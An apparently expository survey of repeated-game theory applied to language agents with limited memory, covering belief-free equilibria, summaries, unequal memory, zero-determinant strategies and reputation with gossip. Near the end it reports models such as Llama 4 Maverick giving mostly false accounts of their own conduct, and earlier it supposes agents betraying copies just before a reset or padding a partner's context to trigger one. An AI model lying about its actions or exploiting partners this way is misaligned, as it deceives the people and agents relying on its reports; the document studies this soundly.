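One way to sustain cooperation without correlated records is to make the partner's beliefs irrelevant. With the usual payoffs and a long game, an agent can do this by always cooperating after its partner cooperates. After the partner defects, the agent cooperates with a probability of about one third if it cooperated in that round itself, and about two thirds if it also defected. If the agent starts by cooperating and its record is accurate, its partner earns 3 points a round on average whatever the partner does, so the partner has no reason to work out what the agent remembers. Game theorists call this kind of equilibrium belief-free. According to *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012), Ely and Välimäki showed in 2002 that such strategies can come close to full cooperation when private records are almost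 perfect.

But a partner who earns the same from every move has no reason to prefer cooperating. The probabilities also have to match δ exactly. If the agent sets them for δ = 0.998, a partner who expects a slightly shorter game does better by defecting, while one who expects a slightly longer game does better by always cooperating, and so stops punishing. This is why Cavounidis and colleagues' requirement eliminates these equilibria. Liu and colleagues told the agents in their experiments that the chance of another round was 99%, but deployed agents rarely know this chance.

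Small, private variations in payoffs can also eliminate equilibria. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) studies games in which players move one at a time and all but at most one of them cannot observe events far enough in the past. It shows that only Markov equilibria, in which players ignore any past event that doesn't affect present or future payoffs, have a close counterpart when each player's payoffs vary slightly and privately from round to round.

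For example, two agents might take turns deciding whether to give something up to help the other, with each seeing the last three moves. When A moves, the oldest move it sees will have left B's window by B's next turn, so no later choice can depend on it. A's options therefore have the same consequences whatever that move was. A could respond to it only if two options were equally good, and even a small private preference would break such a tie. So A ignores the oldest move, and each agent in effect sees only two. The same argument then removes the second move and the third, so neither agent ever helps the other.

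An earlier version of the paper covers players who know the whole past but use only a fixed window of it, which is closer to the situation of language agents. The result does not apply when players move at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents can then respond to an old event in the same round, and each has a reason to because the other does, as in the two-round rule. An experimenter who has agents reply in turn may therefore remove cooperative equilibria that a history window would otherwise allow.

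Pęski's theorem does cover simultaneous moves, and it holds however patient the players are. It makes three assumptions:

- Each player's private record can take infinitely many values, and these are connected. However one divides a player's possible records into two groups, some record in one group leads to almost the same beliefs about the others as some record in the other group.
- Each player sorts the possible pasts into finitely many categories at each point in the game and bases all later behavior on the category.
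- Small, smoothly varying private shocks affect each player's payoffs in every round.

Under these conditions, every equilibrium consists of one-shot equilibria in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means constant defection if the payoff shocks are small. Suppose an agent sorts its partner's conduct into "trustworthy" and "hostile". Some records on either side of the boundary lead to almost the same beliefs, and so to almost the same best move. For some payoff shocks, the agent would then be making a mistake on one side of the boundary unless it behaves the same way in both categories.

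All three assumptions matter. Pęski constructs games with finitely many private signals that have equilibria in which players respond to the past, and shows that such equilibria can also exist when players have unlimited memory. An approximate version of the theorem covers finite records that are almost connected. But with the payoffs used here and δ = 0.998, its formula applies only if Pęski's measure of disconnectedness, which runs from 0 to 1, is below about one in a million.

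*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) shows a related limit for large groups. It uses differential privacy, a condition that limits how much one player's action can change the probability of any signal. If the signals players receive each round meet a strict enough version of this condition, the players approximately play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. Giving each of 100 agents only the summary "most of the group contributed" could come close to meeting the condition, since a single defection hardly changes the probability of that summary.

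### Which conditions summaries would meet

Language agents clearly have finite memory, as Pęski's theorem requires. Whether they meet its other conditions depends on what they record. If they record only cooperation and defection, each round has few possible entries and the exact theorem does not apply. If they judge each other from long conversations, the record has a vast number of possible values, with many gradations between trust and suspicion, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

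Agents that rely on summaries also don't have bounded recall, because a sentence such as "the partner betrayed us early on" can survive repeated compaction. The turn-taking argument depends on old events disappearing, so it need not apply to these agents. But two agents can then stay in different states indefinitely, and Mailath and Morris find that strict equilibria fail in that situation.

The positive theorems depend on the agents' summaries agreeing. None of the experiments described so far compared two players' summaries, so they don't show how likely an offence listed in one is to appear in the other. Salle and colleagues' results for coding agents give a rough idea of the range. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept a given rule about 83% of the time. Two copies of Opus would therefore disagree about a rule 28% of the time if their errors were independent, and never if they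 always made the same omissions. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a given rule only 9% of the time, so it would disagree with Opus about 77% of the time if their errors were independent.

Two copies of one model probably make some of the same mistakes, since they share training and often instructions. If both are told to drop stale details, both may forget the same old betrayal. But in a test by Tirmazi and colleagues, three summaries of one list of addresses, all written by the same model, led to different guesses, which suggests that copies don't always make the same mistakes. In a game, each copy also sees the play from its own side and may summarize its own reasoning along with the moves.

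Agents that make the same memory errors coordinate more easily, but they can also exploit those errors. An agent that knows its own summaries omit small betrayals can expect the same of a copy of itself, and can betray that copy in small ways just before a reset.

Invented offences threaten agreement more than omitted ones, because one agent's invention is unlikely to appear in the other's summary. Suppose 2.4% of A's summaries contain a false offence, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b invented restrictions in Chu's new office and coding tasks. Suppose also that a real offence precedes 1% of resets and each agent's summary keeps 83% of them. When A's summary lists an offence, B's also lists it only about 21% of the time, below the 40% at which punishing becomes worthwhile under the two-round rule. If real offences precede 10% of resets, B's summary lists it 64% of the time. These rates come from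 very different work, so they only illustrate how quickly a reasonable agent could lose confidence in its own summary.

### Ways to bring the records back together

The most direct remedy is a shared log, in which a program records every move and shows both agents the same text. Any mistakes in the log are then the same for both agents. If the program misrecords one round in a thousand and both agents follow the two-round rule, they defect together for two rounds after each error and cooperate 99.8% of the time. At 20 tokens a round, reading the full log before every move of a 500-round game takes about 2.5 million tokens per agent. That costs $25 at Claude Fable 5's full input rate, and far less if the provider discounts text it has recently processed. Showing only the latest rounds and a few totals would be even cheaper. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, long lists of past rounds also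 often reduced cooperation.

A shared log of moves needs an operator that neither agent can influence, and agents from competing companies may not have one. Even with such a log, the agents could disagree about what a promise meant or whether a defection was justified.

An agreed summary could include such judgments, but the agents have reasons to argue over it. If the first offender has to make amends, the agent named as the offender loses 3 points and the other gains 2, so each benefits from blaming the other. The agents also need a fallback rule for when they cannot agree, and an agent that prefers the fallback can refuse to sign.

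A neutral third party can take over the task. Aoyagi (2005) analyzes a mediator who collects each player's private information and gives each one a non-binding instruction about what to do next. This can support cooperation if the other players' reports, taken together, reveal almost perfectly what each player did. For language agents, the mediator could be another model that reads both agents' summaries after a reset and tells them whether to punish. The mediator adds at least one model call per reset, and the agents have to trust it. Its instructions also must not let either agent gain from a false report.

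In Mailath and Olszewski's construction, the agents set aside every T-th round as an announcement, so they need neither a log nor a mediator. If both cooperate in that round, they cooperate in the next block, and otherwise both defect throughout it. Both agents then rely on a single recent round that both have seen, even if their records otherwise differ. A program could place the announcement in the last round before a reset and keep that round word for word. Both agents must know which round that is, which is difficult if their contexts fill at different speeds. In the simplest version of the strategy, one accidental defection in the announcement round also does lasting damage, because cooperation resumes only after both agents cooperate in a later announcement round.

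Agents that can exchange messages can also ask each other about the past. A could write, "My notes say you defected in round 12. Is that right?" B will deny it whether or not it happened, so the answer proves little without a log. Explaining a punishment is more useful. If A says it is defecting because of round 12, B knows A is not starting a new quarrel and can choose not to retaliate. But an agent that wants to exploit B can give the same explanation, and B cannot tell the difference. Accepting an excuse that B cannot check is a form of forgiveness, so the same limit applies, and in a long game B should accept such excuses at most a third of the time.

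## Agents with unequal memory

Agents that keep different accounts of the past often keep different amounts of it too. One company's agent may hold a whole game in a million-token context window, while its partner runs on a smaller model and works from a summary or the last ten rounds. Against some opponents, the longer record gives an agent no advantage.

### Playing against a fixed rule

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) consider two players, X and Y, who play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. X follows a fixed rule, possibly random, that depends only on the last round, such as "after a defection, forgive with probability one third". Y may remember any number of rounds. Press and Dyson prove that whatever strategy Y uses, Y could replace it with one that remembers only the last round without changing either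 player's average payoff.

The proof uses the fact that average payoffs depend only on how often each of the four possible outcomes of a round occurs. One can group the rounds by the outcome of the previous round. Within a group, X always cooperates with the same probability, because X remembers only that outcome. Y's choices within the group may also depend on older rounds, but those rounds don't help Y predict X's next move. Replacing Y's behavior in each group with its average cooperation rate therefore leaves the frequencies of the four outcomes unchanged.

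For example, suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y defects every tenth round, which requires Y to count rounds. The table shows one cycle of ten rounds.

| Outcome of a round | Times per cycle | What Y does next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | Cooperates 7 times, defects once |
| Only Y defects | 1 | Cooperates |
| Only X defects | 1 | Cooperates |

A player that can't count could defect with probability 1/8 after mutual cooperation and otherwise cooperate. Its defections would come at irregular intervals, but each outcome would occur as often as before, and both players would still average 2.9 points a round.

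The argument also works for longer windows. If X follows a fixed rule based on the last ten rounds, Y gains nothing from remembering an eleventh.

A player with a one-round memory can even exploit one that remembers every round. Suppose X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y alone defected, 7/26 after X alone defected, and never after mutual defection. Press and Dyson show that X's average payoff then exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does, whatever Y does. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives Y 1.91 points a round and X 3.73. Other rules of this kind, which they call zero-determinant strategies, fix the partner's average payoff at any chosen value between 1 and 3. One of them is the rule described earlier that gives a partner 3 points a round whatever it does.

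### Opponents that change, games that end, opponents one doesn't know

#### An opponent that adapts

Press and Dyson assume that X's rule stays the same. If X might change it, Y has a reason to defect, lowering both payoffs, in the hope that X will offer a fairer split. But X can notice this resistance only by following Y's behavior over time. An agent that sees only one round and takes its rule from fixed instructions can't do that, so Y gains nothing by resisting. A short memory can therefore strengthen a player's position by making its demands non-negotiable.

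Y also has to work out that cooperating raises its own payoff. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments with people in which a long interaction and knowledge of the opponent could each bring play closer to Press and Dyson's prediction. Some participants did not cooperate more even with a long time to learn.

#### A game with a last round

The theorem concerns a game that goes on indefinitely. If the game has a known end, an agent that can count the rounds can still gain by defecting in the last one, but against tit-for-tat this adds only 2 points to the 1,500 that steady cooperation earns in 500 rounds.

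#### An unknown opponent

The one-round strategy that matches Y's long-memory strategy depends on X. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the game against X for some time to find it. A player that doesn't know its opponent therefore can't choose the matching strategy in advance.

If the opponent always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat, an agent can find out which by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2.

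| Opponent | Its moves in rounds 1 and 2 | Best play from round 3 | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defects | Defect, defect | Defect | 1 |

An agent that sees only the last round can't earn all three payoffs. To keep earning 3 against tit-for-tat, it must keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, so it can exploit the first opponent only by defecting in round 1. It must then keep defecting after a successful defection, and also after mutual defection to avoid losing points to the third opponent. Against tit-for-tat, these rules lead to permanent mutual defection. A one-word note, such as "tit-for-tat", would solve the problem.

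Knowing the opponent also matters when many strategies compete. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies generally do not last in evolving populations, but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and adjust to them.

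### Exploiting a short window

A partner can also exploit the length of an agent's record. Suppose an agent sees the last ten rounds and tolerates one defection among them. This is sensible if a cooperative partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, since about 9% of ten-round windows would then contain exactly one accidental defection. But if the partner deliberately defects every tenth round, the agent always sees exactly one defection and never retaliates. The partner then earns (9 × 3 + 5)/10 = 3.2 points a round, and the agent earns 2.7.

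Over 500 rounds the partner defects 50 times, but accidents would cause only about five defections. A running total would show the difference. If the agent used cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 2, it would ignore the first two defections and defect once in response to each later one. Defecting every tenth round would then earn the partner 2.9 a round, less than it would earn by always cooperating.

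In line with Press and Dyson's theorem, the exploiter doesn't need a long memory. It only has to check that it hasn't defected in the last nine rounds. The agent loses because its rule forgives any defection that comes long enough after the previous one. It could fix this without a longer window by forgiving at random, at a rate no higher than the one-third limit for generous tit-for-tat.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies strategies that never defect first and respond to the partner's last *n* moves. The researchers identify which of these strategies make full cooperation the partner's best reply, and show that they can sustain cooperation even if the partner has a longer memory.

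A longer memory offers stronger protection. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) describes "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with copies of themselves and never let a partner earn more than they do. No strategy with one-round memory does both. Tit-for-tat comes close because a partner can never get more than one unanswered defection ahead of it, but a single accidental defection ends full cooperation between two copies.

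### When only one record is erased

Suppose both agents know that A keeps the full record, while the program that runs B erases B's record after round 100 and leaves no summary. If A defects in round 100, it gains 2 points, and B will have no record of the defection in round 101. B can foresee this, and it earns 1 point instead of 0 if it defects in round 100 too.

When only B's memory is reset after round 100, A remembers any defection in that round but gains nothing by punishing it. B's moves from round 101 on don't depend on what happened before the reset, so A's best course is the same whether or not B defected. Unless A has two equally good courses, punishing B would leave A worse off, so B has nothing to lose by defecting. Once both are sure to defect in round 100, the same reasoning applies to round 99 and every earlier round, so erasing one record can do as much damage as erasing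 both.

Expecting betrayal causes a much larger loss than the betrayal itself. Suppose B's record disappears after rounds 100, 200, 300 and 400 of a 500-round game. If B suspects nothing, a partner that defects just before each reset gains 8 points, and B loses 12 of the 1,500 points it would have earned. If both agents expect the betrayals and defect in every round, each loses 1,000 points.

In practice, A may not know when B's program will reset its context. Against tit-for-tat, A gains 2 by defecting but loses 3 in the next round unless a reset comes first. In a long game, defecting is therefore worthwhile only if A thinks the chance of a reset before B's next move is more than one in three. A could raise that chance by sending B long messages, which take up space in B's context window.

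A summary removes A's incentive to defect if it reliably records a defection that B hasn't answered yet. For tit-for-tat, the two-thirds reliability calculated earlier is enough, and keeping the latest round word for word guarantees that the defection is recorded. B can then retaliate in round 101, so A has a reason to cooperate in round 100, and B no longer has to expect a betrayal.

A still has the only full record, so if B's summary wrongly lists an offence and B punishes it, A can see that the punishment is a mistake. Under tit-for-tat, A can end the quarrel by cooperating anyway, though this loses it 3 points. But if A claims that B broke a promise in round 40, B can't check, and A gains if B accepts the blame.

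### Two rounds against eighty

Liu and colleagues tested unequal memory by pairing two copies of the same model, one that saw two rounds and one that saw 80. The table shows cooperation rates in the Trust Game.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Agent with 2 rounds, mixed pair | Agent with 80 rounds, mixed pair | Both see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 38.0% | 17.7% | 9.5% |
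| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.2% | 32.3% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% |

In every mixed pair, the agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 10 points for Mistral-7B and 28 for Llama-4-Scout. For four of the five models, the agent with the short record also cooperated less than it did with a partner whose record was equally short. It was more forgiving than its partner but still responded to defection.

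The two agents had different payoffs as well as different memory windows. The agent with the two-round window was always Player 1. Judging from reasoning that Liu and colleagues quote, Player 1 gains by defecting alone but Player 2 does not, so Player 2's main reason to defect is the fear that Player 1 will. Liu and colleagues did not swap the roles, so the gap may reflect the role as well as the memory.

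They also report only cooperation rates for the mixed pairs, which aren't always enough to determine which agent earned more. Player 1's average payoff also depends on how often both agents cooperated in the same round. For Llama-4-Scout, the possible payoffs fall in a narrow enough range to tell: the short-memory agent earned between 3.7 and 4.0 points a round, and its partner between 4.5 and 4.8. The forgiving agent therefore earned less than its partner and no more than the 4 points it would have earned from constant mutual defection. For the other four models, either agent could have earned more.

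The answer is clearer in the three-player public goods game, because the cooperation rates determine each player's average payoff. A player who always keeps its point earns at least 1. The next table covers groups in which one agent has two rounds in view and the other two agents have 80. Its payoffs are calculated from the reported cooperation rates.

| Model | Short-memory agent contributes | Long-memory agents contribute | Short-memory agent earns | Long-memory agents earn | Each earns if all see 2 rounds |
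|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9% | 58.7% | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 5.0% | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90.7% | 89.8% | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 48.8% | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 100% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the one forgiving agent, which had a shorter memory than its two partners, earned less than it would have by never contributing. The two long-memory agents exploited it, but they still earned less than each member of a group in which everyone saw two rounds. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. For both models, longer memory helped agents earn more than their short-memory partner but lowered everyone's earnings.

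Liu and colleagues conclude that groups do worse as long-memory agents replace short-memory ones. This holds for Mistral-7B, whose cooperation rate fell from 76.3% with no long-memory agents to 61.8% with one, 56.0% with two and 50.8% with three. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 47.4% to 28.2% and 15.9%, then rose to 21.2% with three. That last average has a standard deviation of 22 points, however, and the main experiment gave 5.2% for the same condition. Llama-4-Scout cooperated more in mixed groups (88.7% and 90.1%) than in groups with only short memories (82.6%), and its rate fell below that only when all three agents saw 80 rounds, to 45.8%. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in every group.

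### Memory trained to beat an opponent

In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find and use an opponent's weaknesses, whereas the agents in Liu and colleagues' test did not set out to exploit anyone's short memory. After each game, the model reads what happened and its own previous notes, then writes a new memory of at most 512 tokens. The memory contains a diagnosis of the opponent's strategy, a list of hypotheses with the confidence in each, and advice for the next game. A second language model, which the training leaves unchanged, then plays with that memory in its prompt. The training rewards each memory according to the result of the next game.

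Qwen2.5-14B played limit Texas hold'em poker and six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against language models that followed strategies written into their prompts. The table shows average results over five games, measured in chips per game for poker and in rounds won minus rounds lost per match for rock-paper-scissors.

| What the player had | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.43 | −1.36 |
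| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| Advice from experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| The trained 512-token memory | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The full record barely helped the player. Even a correct description of the opponent helped little, because the player still had to work out how to respond. The trained memory supplied that response, and it also worked for a much larger player, Qwen3-235B, without further training. A short text can therefore be more useful than the complete history for exploiting an opponent, at least one that sticks to a strategy.

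Opponents that changed were harder to exploit. The poker result fell from 2.03 to 1.21 when the opponent switched every two games, and to 1.25 when the opponent had its own memory, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues explain that their model updates its beliefs only after seeing evidence, so its notes can be out of date when an opponent deliberately reverses its behavior.

In both games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players had no reason to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a memory trained the same way might record that a partner tolerates one defection in ten rounds, or just as well that the partner plays tit-for-tat and the best advice is to cooperate. Training on the next game's result alone would favor the first kind of lesson, because it gives no credit for cooperation whose benefits come later.

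## Reputation among many partners when records are short

An agent can retaliate only against a partner it meets again. If it meets a different stranger every round, it may remember every betrayal and never be able to respond to one. Strangers can still cooperate if each knows how the other has treated third parties. An agent using reputation helps those who helped others, rather than those who helped it, as in direct reciprocity.

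*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies reputation with a donation game. Each round, a program pairs agents at random and makes one of them the donor. The donor can give up c points so that the other agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Donors and recipients then swap roles and get new partners, and no two agents meet twice. If only the recipient learns what the donor did, refusing has no later consequences, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for every donor to refuse. If everyone learns it, a donor who refuses saves c but can lose b in the next round, when it is the recipient. Cooperation is then possible if δ ≥ c/b. In the experiments, b = 5 and c = 1, so the threshold is 0.2.

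The full record of such a game grows quickly. If 100 agents make 50 donations a round and each donation takes 20 tokens to record, the record fills a million-token window in 1,000 rounds. A donor deciding about one stranger needs very little of it. A reputation summarizes the stranger's past conduct, often as just "good" or "bad", so some different histories get the same description.

### A justified refusal

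Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring (1998) raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers it when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. In the simplest version, one bit records whether the agent helped the last time it was a donor. Under an alternative rule called standing, a donor's reputation also depends on whom it refused, so refusing a bad agent does no harm. The table shows what happens under both rules after D refuses B by mistake. Everyone starts out good, and donors help only good recipients.

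| Round | Donor and recipient | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D meets B | D refuses and becomes bad | D refuses and becomes bad |
| 2 | A meets D | A refuses and becomes bad | A refuses and stays good |
| 3 | E meets A | E refuses and becomes bad | E helps and stays good |
| 4 | F meets E | F refuses and becomes bad | F helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, a single mistake leads to a refusal in every later round, and each refusal wastes b − c = 4 points. If 1% of moves go wrong, the share of donors who help drifts down to 50% because, as in tit-for-tat with a faulty memory, each donor copies a bit that errors keep flipping. Under standing, a mistake causes one further refusal, and D becomes good again by helping its next recipient. About 98% of donors then help.

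Image scoring also gives A no reason to punish D. A saves 1 point by refusing but loses 5 in the next round, when E refuses A. A selfish A therefore helps D, and if every donor does the same, D has nothing to lose by refusing people. Zhu and colleagues' example of a cooperative strategy, in which donors help only recipients who have never defected, has the same problem if refusing a defector counts as a defection. Under standing, A saves the point and loses nothing, so A's threat to refuse D is credible.

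Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) compared possible rules for judging donors and identified eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the leading eight.

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor's move | Donor's new reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | Helps | Good |
| Good or bad | Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good |
| Good | Bad | Helps | Depends on the rule |
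| Bad | Bad | Helps | Depends on the rule |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Depends on the rule |

Each of the three open cases can go either way, which gives the eight rules. People may not judge with this much care. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment in which simple scoring explained human choices better than standing did.

### Working out a reputation from a short record

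Standing takes only one bit per agent if somebody keeps the bit up to date. An observer who works out an agent's standing from past moves needs far more information. To judge the entry "A refused D", the observer must know whether D was bad at the time, which depends on whom D had refused and whether that agent was good.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a version of standing can sustain cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium when agents see the whole history, including their partners' past partners. If the record drops everything older than k rounds, they prove only that cooperation is possible in an equilibrium that may not be subgame perfect.

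The record that standing requires also grows exponentially with the number of rounds it covers. In Tewolde and colleagues' prompts, the richer kind of record lists an agent's recent matches and, under each, the opponent's earlier matches, and so on back to the edge of the window. A simple record of k rounds contains k matches, while the richer one contains 2ᵏ − 1, or 7 matches for three rounds and 1,023 for ten. At 20 tokens a match, one agent's record would exceed a million-token context window at 16 rounds. A program could save space by listing each match once, or by replacing the record with the agent's current label, which takes one bit and, if correct, is more useful here than an exact record of the last ten rounds.

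The label also has to be the same for everyone. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in which some of the leading-eight rules become unstable once observers hold different records. If E doesn't know that D was bad, E mistakes A's justified refusal to help D for an offence. This kind of disagreement can start with a difference between two agents' summaries, and it then spreads through the population.

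### When customers see only recent conduct

In an economic model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), a firm serves a new customer in each period. Customers see only what the firm did in the last few periods, and think it may be a kind of firm that never cheats. An ordinary firm therefore repeats a cycle in which it behaves well until its past cheating is no longer visible, then cheats customers who have come to trust it.

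Suppose an ordinary firm never cheated when its record was clean. A firm one period away from a clean record would have just as much to lose by cheating and no more to gain, provided that cheating a trusting customer is at least as profitable as cheating a wary one. So it would not cheat either, nor would a firm two periods away, and so on. Customers would then trust the firm whatever its record showed, so it would lose nothing by cheating and would cheat, which contradicts the assumption.

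An experimenter could look for this pattern in a selling agent whose buyers see its last ten sales. The agent's lapses should come soon after its record clears, rather than at a steady rate.

#### Why a vaguer record can work better

Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) study a large population of lenders and borrowers in which a default stays on record for a fixed number of periods. Suppose that number is three, lenders refuse anyone with a default on record, and defaulting is worth as much to a borrower as 2.5 periods of credit. The table shows what a borrower would do if a lender made an exception and lent to it now.

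| Borrower's latest default | Periods without credit if it repays | Periods without credit if it defaults | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or three periods ago | 0 | 3 | Repays |
| Two periods ago | 1 | 3 | Defaults |
| One period ago | 2 | 3 | Defaults |

If records cover the last three periods and show the date of each default, lenders can safely lend to a borrower whose default is three periods old. Exclusion then lasts only two periods, which is too short to outweigh the gain from defaulting, so every borrower defaults and lending stops. If records show only whether a borrower has defaulted in those three periods, lenders can't tell which defaulters are safe. Two thirds of the borrowers with a default on record would default again, so lenders who lose money at those odds refuse them all. Exclusion then lasts the full three periods, which is long enough that borrowers with clean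 records repay.

Bhaskar and Thomas's general result concerns equilibria that survive small private variations in payoffs, the same condition that ruled out cooperation between agents taking turns. No such equilibrium sustains trust when records are short and exact, but some can when records are coarser. A program that shows only "defaulted within the last three rounds" may therefore support more trust than one that shows the round of the default. This advantage disappears if borrowers can prove when they defaulted, because those whose defaults are about to drop off the record would want to prove it.

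#### Whether a reputation lasts

Suppose a firm's work passes inspection 90% of the time when it makes an effort and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it slacks off in every tenth period, its pass rate falls to 86%. Over 20 periods, chance moves the pass rate by about 7 points, so customers who see only those periods will rarely notice the drop. Over 2,000 periods, chance moves it by less than 1 point, so the 4-point drop is easy to see.

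Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove a general version of this for noisy records that customers never lose. A player can't indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's true character. Monte (2013) finds that reputations can be permanent when the player judging them has bounded memory, because a player with a limited number of memory states and noisy evidence may never become certain of the truth. A short record can therefore preserve a dishonest agent's good reputation or an honest agent's bad one.

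### Language agents with three rounds of record

Tewolde and colleagues compared play with a fixed partner to play with changing ones. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The models played the same four kinds of game as in Liu and colleagues' experiments on history windows, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and could see the last three rounds. With changing partners, a simple record showed each agent's own past matches, and a richer one also showed the past matches of its earlier opponents. The table shows the models' average payoffs on a scale where universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%.

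| Game | Single round | Fixed partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, richer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust Game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates drastically when partners vary, apparently referring to the drop from 59% to 32% or 23%. Reputation didn't help in the Traveler's Dilemma. Doing well with one partner also didn't carry over to doing well with many. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average with a fixed partner (65%) and the lowest with new ones (20% and 9%), while Qwen3-30B had the highest with new partners (40% and 32%).

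Agents did worse with the richer record in all four games. The difference is clear in the public goods game and the Trust Game, but in the other two it could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of visible rounds and the continuation probability, and agents did better with the richer record than with the simple one in two of the five settings. They report that agents cooperated more under reputation when the window was shorter. Payoffs were highest with two rounds in view, but under both kinds of record agents earned slightly more with four rounds than with three.

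Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. With the simple record, this resembles image scoring, because an agent that refused to cooperate with a defector looks the same as one that exploited a cooperator. The richer record gave agents enough information to tell the two apart, but payoffs still fell. Agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which is hard to explain by either rule.

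This experiment varies how much information agents have but keeps its form the same. The agents read raw moves, cut off after a few rounds, and no model summarizes them. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputations with built-in labels such as "good" and "bad" to future research.

### Gossip in sentences and in single bits

Agents that can't observe each other's dealings can still hear about them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment in which people based their choices on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable. Zhu and colleagues let language agents use third-party reports in the donation game. After each donation, the recipient, who is the only witness, sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In a second version, the recipient can send only a 1 or a 0. The table gives the share of donors who helped,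 averaged over five runs with δ = 0.99.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip in words | One bit, agreed meaning | One bit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
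| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a compressed reputation. Four models did as well with one bit as with whole sentences, as long as everybody knew that 1 meant approval. For o4-mini, this shared meaning mattered much more than the length of the record, and without it the model fell from 99% to 20%. In one explanation, it reasoned that a signal with no agreed meaning could not bring it any future benefit.

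Zhu and colleagues conclude that single bits can't fully replace written gossip, because the other four models cooperated less with bits than with words. But results varied a lot from run to run, and none of the four drops is larger than about 1.2 standard errors. Five runs per model are too few to show that words helped.

The experiment shortens each report, but every agent still sees all the gossip so far. Games are also short, with each agent acting as donor only four times. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when old reports disappear or when a model merges many of them into one summary. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that putting all the gossip into every prompt would not work for large populations, and suggest retrieving only messages about the current partner. This search is easier than in a two-player game because the program can search by the partner's name. Under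 the standing norm, though, it would also have to retrieve messages about the partner's earlier partners.

An agent that reports on another's behavior may have an interest in the reputation that results. When A refuses to donate to the defector D, the only witness is D, who has no reason to call the refusal justified. Zhu and colleagues let donors add their own accounts of what they did. The reasoning version of DeepSeek still cooperated every time and always told the truth. Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 15%, and only 15% of its reports were true. Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether. For Llama and Qwen, the extra information reduced cooperation because much of it was false.

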